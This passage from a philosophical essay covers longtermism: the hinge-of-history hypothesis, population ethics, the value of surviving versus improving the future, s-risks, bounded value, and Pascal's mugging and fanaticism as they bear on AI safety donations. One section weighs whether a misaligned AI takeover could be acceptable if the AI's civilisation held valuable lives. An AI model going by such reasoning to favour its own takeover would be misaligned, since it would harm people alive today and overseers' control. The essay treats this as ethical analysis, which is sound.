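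MacAskill's main argument, as quoted in Mogensen's *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), is about probability. If people settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be 10²⁴ people still to come. Someone who knew nothing about their place among them would have a one in a million trillion chance (10⁶ ÷ 10²⁴) of being among the million most influential.

Evidence can overcome very long odds, as it does whenever a lottery winner checks the ticket. MacAskill thinks the evidence that we live at the hinge of history is not strong enough, but that conclusion depends heavily on the starting probability. Only about 100 billion people have lived so far, so if 10²⁴ more are coming, people alive today are among the first ten-trillionth of humanity. Being this early has a starting probability of about one in ten trillion, yet it is true on MacAskill's own assumptions. Since early people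 can affect everyone who comes later, it seems odd to give each of the 10²⁴ the same chance of being highly influential. One response, *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, objects that MacAskill doesn't discuss in detail how to choose the starting probability.

Mogensen raises a different objection, that MacAskill's version of the hypothesis assumes humanity will spread to the stars, whereas Parfit called this the hinge of history because humanity might not survive it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, one person in 7,700 is among the million most influential people from now on. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 ÷ 7,700, or one in 77,000, to the starting probability. This is still small, but it is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure, and ordinary evidence could overcome it.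 To get the starting probability, one has to average 1/N over the possible population sizes N, which gives a very different result from dividing 1 by the average population.

MacAskill also argues that influence has been growing. A well-educated European in 1600 knew almost nothing about how long humanity might last and held moral beliefs that most people now reject. People today understand more, and people in 2400 will probably understand more still. Mogensen replies that MacAskill mostly compares the present with the past and says little about whether people in 1600 were more influential than people before them. The comparison also depends on what counts as investment. It is unclear whether founding a movement in 1600 that changed people's values for centuries would count as influence or as an investment in later people's influence.

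For AI, the argument from growing influence depends on whether lock-in is coming. If it isn't, MacAskill is probably right that later generations will be able to do more good. If AI systems fix the course of history this century, money saved for people in 2226 will arrive too late to matter. MacAskill's later work leans towards the second possibility. In 2025 he estimated that about a third of the variance in the future's value will disappear this century, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that the present is unlikely to be exceptional.

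### Whether this century is real

The largest estimates of the future create a further problem for anyone who thinks they can influence it. In 2003 Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can simulate people like their ancestors in detail, almost none that can do so choose to, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation. People in a simulation might feel exactly as if they were alive at the hinge of history, but they would not control any real galaxies.

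If a future held 10⁵⁸ digital lives, and one in a trillion of them were lived in a simulation of the early 21st century, there would be 10⁴⁶ such simulated people, compared with eight billion real ones. Someone who couldn't tell which group they were in would have a chance of about 8 × 10⁻³⁷ of being real. Multiplying this chance by the 10⁵⁸ lives at stake gives an expected stake of only 8 × 10²¹ lives. A future with 10⁴⁸ lives would give the same answer, because it would contain ten billion times fewer simulated people. Beyond a certain point, a larger future no longer gives people today more expected influence.

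Ordinary good deeds don't lose value this way. If simulated people can suffer, curing a simulated child of malaria is worth doing for the child's sake.

One can escape the argument by denying that simulated minds are conscious, but that also removes nearly all of the 10⁵⁸ lives. An estimate of 10¹⁴ lives on Earth, with no digital minds, avoids the problem. It is easier to doubt that anyone would want to simulate this particular century, or that later governments would allow it. With the simplest way of averaging the two cases, a 1% chance that nobody ever simulates this century would bring the expected stake back up to 10⁵⁶ lives.

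## Whether a larger future is a better one

All of these estimates count lives, but a future of 10²⁴ people could be wonderful or dreadful, depending on how their lives went. Even if every life went well, we would still have to decide whether an extra happy person makes the world better at all, and whether the billionth galaxy of happy people adds as much value as the first. Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes, offers several incompatible answers.

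### Four ways to value a trillion lives

Suppose that everyone alive today lives a full life, and then either nobody else is ever born or a trillion more people live good lives. Each life gets a score, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. In this invented example, the 100 billion people who have lived so far average 4 points, and the trillion future people would each get 8.

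On the total view, an outcome's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so the trillion lives add 8 trillion points. On a critical-level view, each life adds its wellbeing minus some positive level. If that level is 3, the same lives add 5 trillion. On the average view, value depends on average wellbeing, which rises from 4 to about 7.6. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for particular people, and somebody who is never born misses nothing, so the trillion lives add nothing.

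The table puts the four on one scale by showing how many times better the extra lives are than a one-point increase in wellbeing for all eight billion people alive today.

| View | A trillion future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Critical-level | 625 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Average | 45 | 50 |
| Person-affecting | 0 | 0 |

Three of the views prefer the long future to extinction, but only the total and critical-level views keep the astronomical stakes. On the average view, no number of lives at 8 points can raise the average by more than 4. If people died in a catastrophe instead of living out their lives, the person-affecting view would condemn that too, but only for the sake of the eight billion. (What AI could do for those eight billion would also weigh heavily, which can be a reason to build it quickly.)

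### What each view has to accept

The standard objection to the total view is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Because only the sum of wellbeing counts, a population of 10¹⁵ people with lives barely worth living, at 0.01 points each, is better than one of a trillion people at 8 points each. MacAskill's draft paper *The Saturation View* notes that, on the total view, even a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering could be part of an excellent outcome if there were enough barely good lives to outweigh them.

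Defenders reply that nobody can picture 10¹⁵ people, so intuitions about them are unreliable. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter added that anyone unsure what makes a life good should set a demanding standard for "barely worth living", and that lives meeting it would be fairly rich. This helps with the first case but hardly with the one involving galaxies of suffering.

A critical-level view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by counting the addition of barely good lives as a loss. But if the critical level is 3, adding a trillion people at 2 points makes the world worse by a trillion points, even if they are all glad to be alive. Adding ten billion people in agony at −50 points makes it worse by only 530 billion, so the view ranks the agony as the better outcome. A defender can lower the critical level toward zero, but this brings the view closer to the total view and its problems. Digital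 minds give the issue practical importance. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) points out that a critical-level view might give negative value to a future of happy beings who each exist very briefly, such as programs run for one task and then shut down.

On the average view, the value of a new life depends on people it never affects. If everyone up to now had averaged 9 points, the trillion good lives would make the world worse. One could count only people who live from now on, but adding people at −40 would still improve a world that averaged −50.

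The average view may also keep more of the astronomical stakes than the table suggests. If N people exist elsewhere with average wellbeing a, adding n people with wellbeing w changes the average by

n(w − a) ÷ (N + n)

The average view ranks outcomes by average wellbeing. If the universe holds enormous numbers of aliens, adding future humans would barely change the total population, so adding a thousand times as many at the same level of wellbeing would change the average by nearly a thousand times as much. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Teruji Thomas show that under certain circumstances many views that don't simply add up lives agree in practice with some view that does. In this case, the average view behaves like a critical-level view, which adds up how far each life's wellbeing is above or below a set level. Here the level is the average wellbeing of everybody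 else. If the aliens are happier than we are, humanity's survival would lower the average.

The person-affecting view fits the common thought that nobody suffers by not being born. But the same reasoning seems to imply that it isn't wrong to create someone whose whole life is agony. Supporters usually reply that people have a reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones, which matches most people's instincts about having children. Applied to the long-run future, however, this reply means that a trillion happy lives would add nothing to the case for survival, while one miserable life would count against it.

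Parfit also pointed out that large policies change who is born. If a government ruined the climate, the people of 2200 couldn't complain that they would have been better off otherwise, because they wouldn't have existed. A supporter can answer by comparing how well people live in each case, whoever they turn out to be. This version gives people a reason to make life go well for any future people, but no reason to make sure that future people exist.

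### Survival multiplied by quality

Forethought's "Better Futures" series also separates these two aims, though it doesn't assume a person-affecting view. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that longtermists have concentrated on whether humanity survives and neglected how good the future will be if it does. The model is

expected value = S × F

where S is the chance of getting through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless, and F is the expected value of the future if that happens, as a share of the best feasible future. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

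MacAskill's own views are close to S = 80% and F = 10%, which gives an expected value of 8%. Perfect survival (S = 100%) would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Perfect quality (F = 100%) would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe. The ratio of the gain from perfect quality to the gain from perfect survival is S(1 − F) ÷ [F(1 − S)], which depends heavily on the values chosen for S and F.

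| S | F | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

Nobody can perfect either survival or quality, so the ratio between the gains from perfecting each is little help in deciding where to spend the next dollar. With survival at 80% and quality at 10%, one more percentage point of quality is worth eight times as much as one more point of survival. But if the same money bought a full point of survival or only a tenth of a point of quality, it would be better spent on survival.

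MacAskill accepts that tractability is the weakest part of the case for improving the quality of the future. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) explains why quality might be harder to improve than the chance of survival. One company can fund research on AI alignment or stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rights for digital minds and rules for dividing up space need laws, and probably treaties. Some of these questions will also come up only when AI is already advancing very fast, so work done now may turn out to be irrelevant. On the other hand, few people work on these questions. At the US government's value of $10 million per life, Americans would in principle pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of everyone in the country dying. Hardly anyone cares as much about whether distant galaxies are put to good use.

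Forethought adds that a world that needs rescuing is probably badly run in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The average F is still 10% and the average chance of survival is still 80%, as in the main example. But 95% of the catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the future saved by preventing one has an expected quality of only 1.9%. With these numbers, making quality perfect would gain about 185 times as much as making survival certain.

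### Whether most surviving futures would fall short

The argument depends on F being low, and Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this isn't intuitively obvious. They define value through gambles. A future is worth 10% of the best feasible one if it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who accepts that F is 10% should therefore prefer an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction to guaranteed survival with its usual range of outcomes.

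Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people underestimate how much could go wrong. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free, with no war and hardly any suffering, even among animals. They think it could still miss most of the available value. It might use only one solar system when billions of galaxies were within reach. Its people might own digital minds that could have had far better lives, or give those minds the vote and lose control of society to them. People might also be wrong about what makes a life good. They might live rich lives full of friendship and achievement when only pleasure matters, or fill the universe with blissful machines when friendship and achievement matter too. A future society might not notice such mistakes, just as slave-owning societies mostly didn't notice what was wrong with them.

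One model treats the value of the future as the product of several factors, such as freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future that scores 0.9 on all of them has a value of 0.59. If one score falls to 0.1, the value drops to 0.066, although the average score is still 0.74. If each score is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, the expected value is 1/32, or about 3%.

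The result depends almost entirely on the assumptions. With two factors the expected value is 25%, and with ten it is 0.1%. If the factors always rise and fall together, because a wise society tends to get most things right, five of them give 17%. If they add up instead of multiplying, the expected value is 50% however many there are. The model shows how a good society could lose most of the possible value, but doesn't establish that this is likely.

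A narrow target is also easier to hit if somebody aims at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aeroplanes, which are common even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one. Similarly, future people with superhuman AI advisers might work out what is best and then do it.

Forethought doubts that most people would. People today agree mainly on the value of things like health and money, which are useful for almost any purpose, and that agreement may break down once people can have as much of both as they want. Objective moral truths, if they exist, may strike most people as too strange to act on, and without such truths, people who start from different values have little reason to end up in the same place. Wealth also doesn't reliably make people generous. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, about 6% of what their fortunes could earn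 at a 5% return.

MacAskill put F below 1% in an earlier book, then raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and later lowered it slightly to 5–10%. A tenfold change within a few years shows how little evidence there is for any particular figure. The case for working on quality is better supported than the estimate. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that reducing existential risk should be the sole priority only if likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Against Maxipok* defended a weaker version of that condition, in which most things that could be locked in and that lead away from the best outcomes would leave the world less than 10% as good as it could have been. If so, preventing bad lock-in would improve quality and would also be very close to what people already mean by reducing existential risk.

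In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader asked why anyone should steer towards a tiny target they will probably miss, when they could improve society step by step and end up somewhere very good. Moorhouse supported part of this in the same thread, warning that scoring futures as fractions of the best possible one makes a low-scoring future sound barren, even though it could still be far better than today's world.

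### Futures with vast suffering

The model S × F also assumes that F is positive. If it is negative, every improvement in humanity's chance of survival makes things worse. Suppose, with invented odds, that survival leads to a happy future 90% of the time and to an equally large future of suffering 10% of the time. If a unit of suffering counts k times as much as a unit of happiness, the expected value of survival is

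0.9 − 0.1k

This is positive if the two count equally, but negative if k is more than 9.

S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Such suffering could happen without anyone wanting it. By Forethought's count, people slaughtered over 70 billion land animals from factory farms in 2025, because factory farming makes meat cheaper. A future economy might treat digital workers with the same indifference. Threats are another possible cause. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her his resources, and she may have to carry out the threat to be believed next time.

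Several arguments support giving suffering more weight than happiness. Many people would refuse a day of the worst possible torture in exchange for a day of the greatest possible bliss. One person's pleasure does nothing for somebody else who is being tortured. It is also plausible that additional happiness eventually adds less and less value, but hard to believe that a world full of agony could get so bad that doubling the agony would hardly matter. Suffering might also take fewer resources to produce than happiness, which would affect the total in the same way as giving suffering extra weight.

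The extreme form of this view, on which only suffering counts, is hard to accept because it ranks an empty universe above a paradise in which one person stubs a toe. More moderate versions depend on comparisons that people may not be able to make. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect he was exaggerating, but think other kinds of mind might be capable of much better experiences than any human has had. Such minds might also be capable of much worse experiences.

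Most longtermists seem to think the future is good on balance, but they aren't sure. One participant in an EA Forum *Discussion Thread* called its value "positive to me, but not robustly so". Preventing extinction is good only if F is above zero, whereas preventing s-risks is good either way. MacAskill writes that s-risks might be the top priority, depending on one's values and on how much anyone can do about them. But his series mostly leaves them out, which Moorhouse says was to keep the argument focused. This omission makes the series' estimates of F hard to interpret, because a small chance of an enormous negative value could change the average completely.

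### Whether AI successors would count

Longtermists usually treat a takeover by misaligned AI as almost as bad as extinction. That is right if the AI feels nothing. If its civilisation contained conscious minds with good lives, an impartial total view would count those lives just as it counts human ones. If the AI future is worth a fraction q of the human one, the long-run loss from a takeover is

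(1 − q) × V

where V is the value of the human future. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that the AI's civilisation would be worthless or as good as ours should set q at 0.5. This halves the loss but leaves it astronomical. If the AI made other minds suffer, q could be negative and the loss would be greater than V.

In principle, q could also be above 1. An impartial total view would then favour the takeover, leaving aside the harm to people alive today, and many people would take this as a good reason to reject the view. Moorhouse contrasts "humanity forever" views, which require a great future to keep recognisably human values, with the "worthy successor" idea, defended by the writer Dan Faggella, which requires it to be radically different. The two camps agree about preventing obvious catastrophes but could disagree completely about what should happen next.

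They also face the practical problem that nobody would know q in advance. An AI that reported great happiness might just be imitating human speech, or it might be conscious but care only about something worthless. This uncertainty is a strong reason not to treat replacement as harmless, even for someone with no attachment to the human species.

An AI takeover could be far worse than human extinction if aliens would otherwise have settled the galaxies the AI takes. Forethought points out that an unconscious AI spreading through space would displace them, whereas a humanity that simply died out would leave room for them.

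### When a second galaxy adds little

So far every extra star has counted for as much as the last, as long as people use it equally well. On such a linear view, a utopia that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible. Alternatively, value might level off. A simple bounded function is

v(x) = x ÷ (x + k)

where x is the number of star systems that people use well and k is the number that achieves half of the maximum. The table sets k at 1, which is an invented figure, and assumes 20 billion reachable galaxies the size of the Milky Way.

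| Star systems used well | Share of maximum, linear | Share of maximum, bounded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 50% |
| 99 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 99% |
| Milky Way (2.5 × 10¹¹) | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 100%, to within 4 parts in a trillion |
| All (5 × 10²¹) | 100% | 100%, to within 1 part in 5 × 10²¹ |

Very little of the size claim remains on the bounded view. A second galaxy adds two trillionths of the maximum value. The whole reachable universe is worth only twice as much as one good solar system, so reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion adds at most two billionths of the value of such a solar system.

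This works only if the bound is low. If k were a billion star systems, the Milky Way would still be worth about a billion times as much as one system, and the stakes would be astronomical until people had settled a good part of the galaxy.

Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a more surprising problem. It is most natural to bound the value of the whole universe, including any aliens. Suppose aliens already have X good star systems, where X is much larger than humanity's x. With k = 1, humanity then adds about x ÷ X². This amount is tiny but proportional to x, so a second galaxy adds about as much as the first, and the view is linear in practice. To avoid this, the bound has to apply to the difference humanity makes. But a view with that kind of bound can prefer one option even when another gives a better chance of reaching every level of total goodness.

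It must also specify how to combine good and bad. Suppose people use every reachable star system well except one, which is full of agony. Applying v to the good and the bad separately and then subtracting gives this future a score of 1 − 0.5, or 50%, so one terrible system out of 5 × 10²¹ cancels half of all possible value. If the bad is subtracted from the good before v is applied, that system hardly matters. But then a future with a million galaxies of suffering, a million galaxies of happiness and one extra happy star system also scores 50%.

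Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude from this that only a narrow and rather implausible range of views makes a near-best future easy to reach. They raise serious objections to that range, but its narrowness isn't a serious objection, since they drew the categories themselves and one view out of many can still be the most likely. Most people's actual values look much more like the bounded function than the linear one.

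MacAskill has since proposed a different kind of bound in Forethought's *The Saturation View*. The paper starts from what it calls the monoculture problem, which is that standard impartial theories favour finding the kind of life that yields the most wellbeing and copying it across endless galaxies. On the saturation view, near-duplicates of a life add less and less value. A second galaxy would then add a good deal if its inhabitants lived differently from those in the first, but almost nothing if they were copies.

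Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that people discover which lives are good by trying them, so no theorist can draw the map of experiences that the view needs. The essay also describes a dilemma that MacAskill acknowledges. If the value of suffering saturates too, a billion tortured lives could count the same as a trillion. If it doesn't, small chances of immense suffering dominate every decision.

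Someone unsure whether value is linear or bounded has no agreed way to average the two views. Setting the value of the best feasible future at 1 on both views has a consequence that Moorhouse and MacAskill call absurd. When astronomers learned, around the 1920s, that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, anyone using this rule would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight in every ordinary decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill tried other methods on a choice between a safe option that mostly leads to common-sense utopia and a risky one with a 70% chance of a near-best future and a 10% chance of dystopia. Some methods favoured the safe option, and one strongly favoured the risky one.

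### One owner and many values

A bound on value also changes how bad it would be for one developer to own almost everything. Suppose it owned 99.99% of the reachable universe and everyone else shared the remaining 0.01%, or two million galaxies. On a linear view, the others could achieve at most 0.01% of what they value, while on the bounded view their share would be enough for practically all of it.

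That depends on the owner leaving them alone. If the owner took the last 0.01% as well, they would get nothing, and a bound would not help them. They might also care what happens in the other 99.99%, especially if the owner filled it with suffering.

The same arithmetic makes trade attractive between people with different moral views. Forethought imagines that most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. A winner-takes-all contest with even odds would give each group, in expectation, 50% of what it wants.

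Two people with linear views usually can't make such a bargain, because each wants every galaxy for a different use. They might agree on something they both value, such as beings who are blissful and wise. But if Annie and Bob want to fill the universe with worship of different gods, splitting it in half gives each 50%, the same share they would expect from the contest.

Trade also requires trading partners, and if a handful of people controlled all the resources, many moral views would have no one to bargain on their behalf. Threats are another danger because an actor that can offer a galaxy can also threaten to fill one with whatever the other side hates most. On a view that counts good and bad separately, carrying out that threat in a single star system could outweigh everything gained from the bargain.

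## When probabilities are tiny or unknown

No matter how valuable a distant galaxy is, people today can only change the odds of what happens there, and one person can usually change them very little. Greaves and MacAskill guess that a $10,000 gift to AI safety reduces the risk of catastrophe by about one in ten billion. If 10²⁴ future lives are at stake, that gift saves 10¹⁴ lives in expectation. Many people don't believe this result even though they can't find a mistake in the multiplication.

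### The mugger's offer

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this suspicion "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the idea into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him tomorrow by magic. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal. He thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises 10¹⁸ extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 100 happy days, compared with the one he would lose, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

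Pascal's mistake may be that he accepts a single probability for every promise, though earlier in the conversation he gives a one-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would bring back 100 livres and a much lower chance for 20,000. If the probability he assigned always fell at least as fast as the promises grew, no promise could tempt him. But the mugger can name a number like 10 to the power of a googol, and Pascal would then have to be more certain that the mugger is lying than anyone can sensibly be about anything.

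Another reply is that some other magician might reward people who keep their wallets. If the two rewards are equally large and equally likely, they cancel out. But they have to match almost exactly. If the reward for refusing is just 2% less likely, paying is still worth two happy days on balance, so Pascal should pay.

Pascal's mugging can be a serious problem even when the mugger doesn't claim magical powers. In Balfour (2021), *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and argues only from plausible claims about the long-term future and realistic odds of affecting it. Suppose, for example, that the stranger is an AI safety researcher and that a $5 pint does a billionth as much good per dollar as the AI safety spending that Greaves and MacAskill consider. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, the pint would save 50 lives in expectation, while $5 spent on malaria nets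 would save about a thousandth of a life.

### Fifty thousand good trades

Fanaticism is the general principle behind these cases. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defines it roughly as the claim that for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value has to accept fanaticism, the view that however small the chance of a prize, a large enough prize would make up for it. If the chance is ε and the alternative is a guaranteed value v, the prize only has to be worth more than v ÷ ε. Fanaticism leaves open whether any particular future is that valuable.

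*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why the principle is hard to reject. Suppose you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives you 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After n swaps, your ticket gives you 10ⁿ years with probability 0.999ⁿ.

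| Swaps | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | 1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 in 10²² |

Each swap looks like an excellent deal because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only a thousandth of its previous value. But anyone who accepts every swap will almost certainly die that night.

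If you refuse at some point, you have to refuse however much the devil adds to the prize, because he could have offered any increase that would have changed your mind. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and they argue against it with a raffle. A ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. Someone offers to change the rules so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. This looks like an obvious improvement. A second change raises the main prize to 100,000 lives and lowers the small one to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, it was right to give up a little probability for a far larger prize.

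Timidity also makes the value of a good deed depend on how well distant strangers are doing. If value has an upper limit and distant galaxies are already full of happy people, the world may be so close to the limit that ending poverty on Earth would hardly improve it. An upper limit can even favor long shots. Suppose people in a utopia believe their history has been wonderful. They might do best to choose actions that would help only in the unlikely case that their historians had lied, because only then would the world be far enough from the limit for help to matter much.

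If you accept every swap, you are what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical. Besides near-certain death, recklessness leads to trouble with the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Whatever you won, you would want to give it back and play again. Given some very weak assumptions, a reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can either save a child from malaria for certain or fund research with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible, and a fanatic would fund the research.

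The remaining option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is no better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If you also think the last ticket is worse than the first, you might pay a penny for each swap and another penny to get your original ticket back. You would then have the ticket you started with and 50,001 fewer pennies, and the same preferences could lead you to repeat the trades.

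### Ignoring small chances

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton (2019) recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Most people would deal with the mugger this way. Monton points out that people who don't ignore such probabilities can be very likely to end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason.

A rule for ignoring tiny probabilities is hard to state well. In a raffle with a million tickets and a different prize for each, every prize has a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who ignored chances that small would consider the whole raffle worthless, even though every ticket wins. Beckstead and Thomas suggest improving the rule by ignoring only the very best and very worst outcomes, up to some total probability, except to break ties. But any threshold produces strange results close to it. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives that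 falls just below the threshold would be no better than a chance of creating one good life that falls just above it.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen has shown that people who discount small probabilities can also fall into money pumps, series of trades that are certain to leave them worse off. According to the EA Forum's *Summary* of her paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, she also argues that discounting wouldn't defeat longtermism, even if it protects people from Pascal's mugger.

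The median AI researcher puts existential risk from AI at 10%, which is too high to ignore under any sensible probability threshold. Ignoring the chance of a vast future among the stars would remove most of the lives in the largest estimates, but Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10¹⁴ lives requires only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years. A much more serious objection is that the chance of any one person making a difference is small enough to ignore.

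### Fanaticism and ancient Egypt

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He doesn't trust the intuition against it, since people are bad at judging small chances. In one experiment, jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance.

His most original argument concerns things nobody can change. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and ranks a one-in-a-billion chance of saving V lives no higher than saving one life for certain, however large V is. The total value of the world also includes things that neither option affects, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Nobody knows exactly how much value these things add, so call the amount B. The safe option gives a total of B + 1. The long shot gives B + V with a chance of one in a billion, and otherwise B.

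The extra life brings the total up to a given target only if B falls short of that target by one life or less, which is very unlikely if B could be almost anything over an enormous range. The long shot succeeds only once in a billion times, but when it does, it brings the total up to the target if B falls short by anything up to V. If V is large enough and B is uncertain enough, the long shot gives a better chance of reaching every possible target. It is then better by stochastic dominance, the rule that an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some.

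In this example, B only needs to follow a Cauchy distribution (a bell curve with very fat tails) with a width of about a billion lives. Someone who rejects fanaticism therefore has to prefer the long shot when she is unsure enough about ancient Egypt, but not when she knows the facts.

An even odder version involves the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists know less about. A researcher could spend years working out exactly how well people lived there. She knows in advance that, whatever she found, she would no longer prefer the long shot. But until she has done the work, she has to prefer it. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

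He concedes that we may know too much about ancient Egypt for the argument to work there. Tarsney, in *Expected Value, to a Point*, looks instead at our ignorance of how many inhabited planets the universe has, which could produce the fat tails the argument needs. Tarsney uses the argument to defend a middle position. Stochastic dominance would require people to follow expected value when the odds aren't too small, but let them decline more extreme long shots. By Wilkinson's account, Tarsney thought it would often favour long shots with odds of one in a billion, and probably much lower. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a donor would need to give $100,000 to AI safety to have a one-in-a-billion effect.

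This works only if the donor cares about the total value of the universe. If she cares about how much difference she makes, B is the same for both options and drops out, and the long shot again looks unlikely to achieve anything. Most donors probably think in terms of the difference they make, though that doesn't show they are right to.

*Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) argues that rational people may have a range of attitudes to extreme risks, from fairly fanatical to fairly anti-fanatical, but it rules out the most comprehensive forms of both. Someone who always preferred a sure improvement to a tiny shift in the odds, whatever was at stake, would have circular preferences. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because the circle could be too long for anyone to exploit in practice.

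### Whether giving to AI safety is a mugging

A 10% risk that AI kills everyone is no more a Pascal's mugging than a 10% risk that a bridge collapses. The mugging problem arises for a donor whose $10,000 changes that risk by only one in ten billion.

Discounting removes the donor's reason to give if she discounts unlikely effects of her own action. If she discounts only unlikely outcomes, she still has to give full weight to cutting the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.99999999%, because 10% is too high to discount. Tarsney points out that the tail rule discounts unlikely outcomes, so it can be just as fanatical as plain expected value about a catastrophe with a moderate probability.

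The second kind of discounting causes trouble when many people follow it. Suppose that 100,000 people are each considering a gift of $10,000, and that together the gifts would cut the risk by one in 100,000. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, that would save 80,000 lives in expectation. Each gift's share of the reduction is one in ten billion, so if every donor ignores effects that small, nobody gives and the group forgoes that expected benefit.

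The EA Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* makes the related point that the case for working on such causes is not fundamentally different from the case for voting. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Few people would call it fanatical to vote in the hope of deciding the election.

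But the comparison with voting has limits. Voters together are certain to decide who wins an election. The 100,000 donors together would have a better chance of preventing a catastrophe than any one of them alone, but that chance would still be only one in 100,000.

Donors to AI safety also can't count on averages. Monton argues that maximising expected value makes sense over very many bets, whereas a person lives only once. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so even very risky choices will pay off somewhere if enough people make them. This reply works well for malaria nets, since a million donors who each have a 1% chance of saving a child will save about 10,000 children. But everyone who gives to AI safety is betting on the same event, because humanity either survives the arrival of advanced AI or doesn't. More donors improve the odds of survival, but there is still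 only one outcome, so their results can't average out.

The same distinction applies to seatbelts. If one car journey has a one-in-four-million chance of killing you, 40,000 journeys add up to a risk of about 1%, so it makes sense to wear a seatbelt every time. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an EA Forum post, agrees with Greaves and MacAskill that wearing one isn't fanatical, but denies that this example justifies any sacrifice whatever for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge payoff.

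The reply about small contributions therefore succeeds if the joint effort has a realistic chance of changing the outcome. If all the world's AI safety work could cut the risk from 10% to 8%, a single researcher is much more like a voter than like Pascal. The reply fails if all that work would change the risk by only one in a trillion, however many people contribute. In either case, the individual still has to ask how much one more contribution adds.

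### When caution favours extinction

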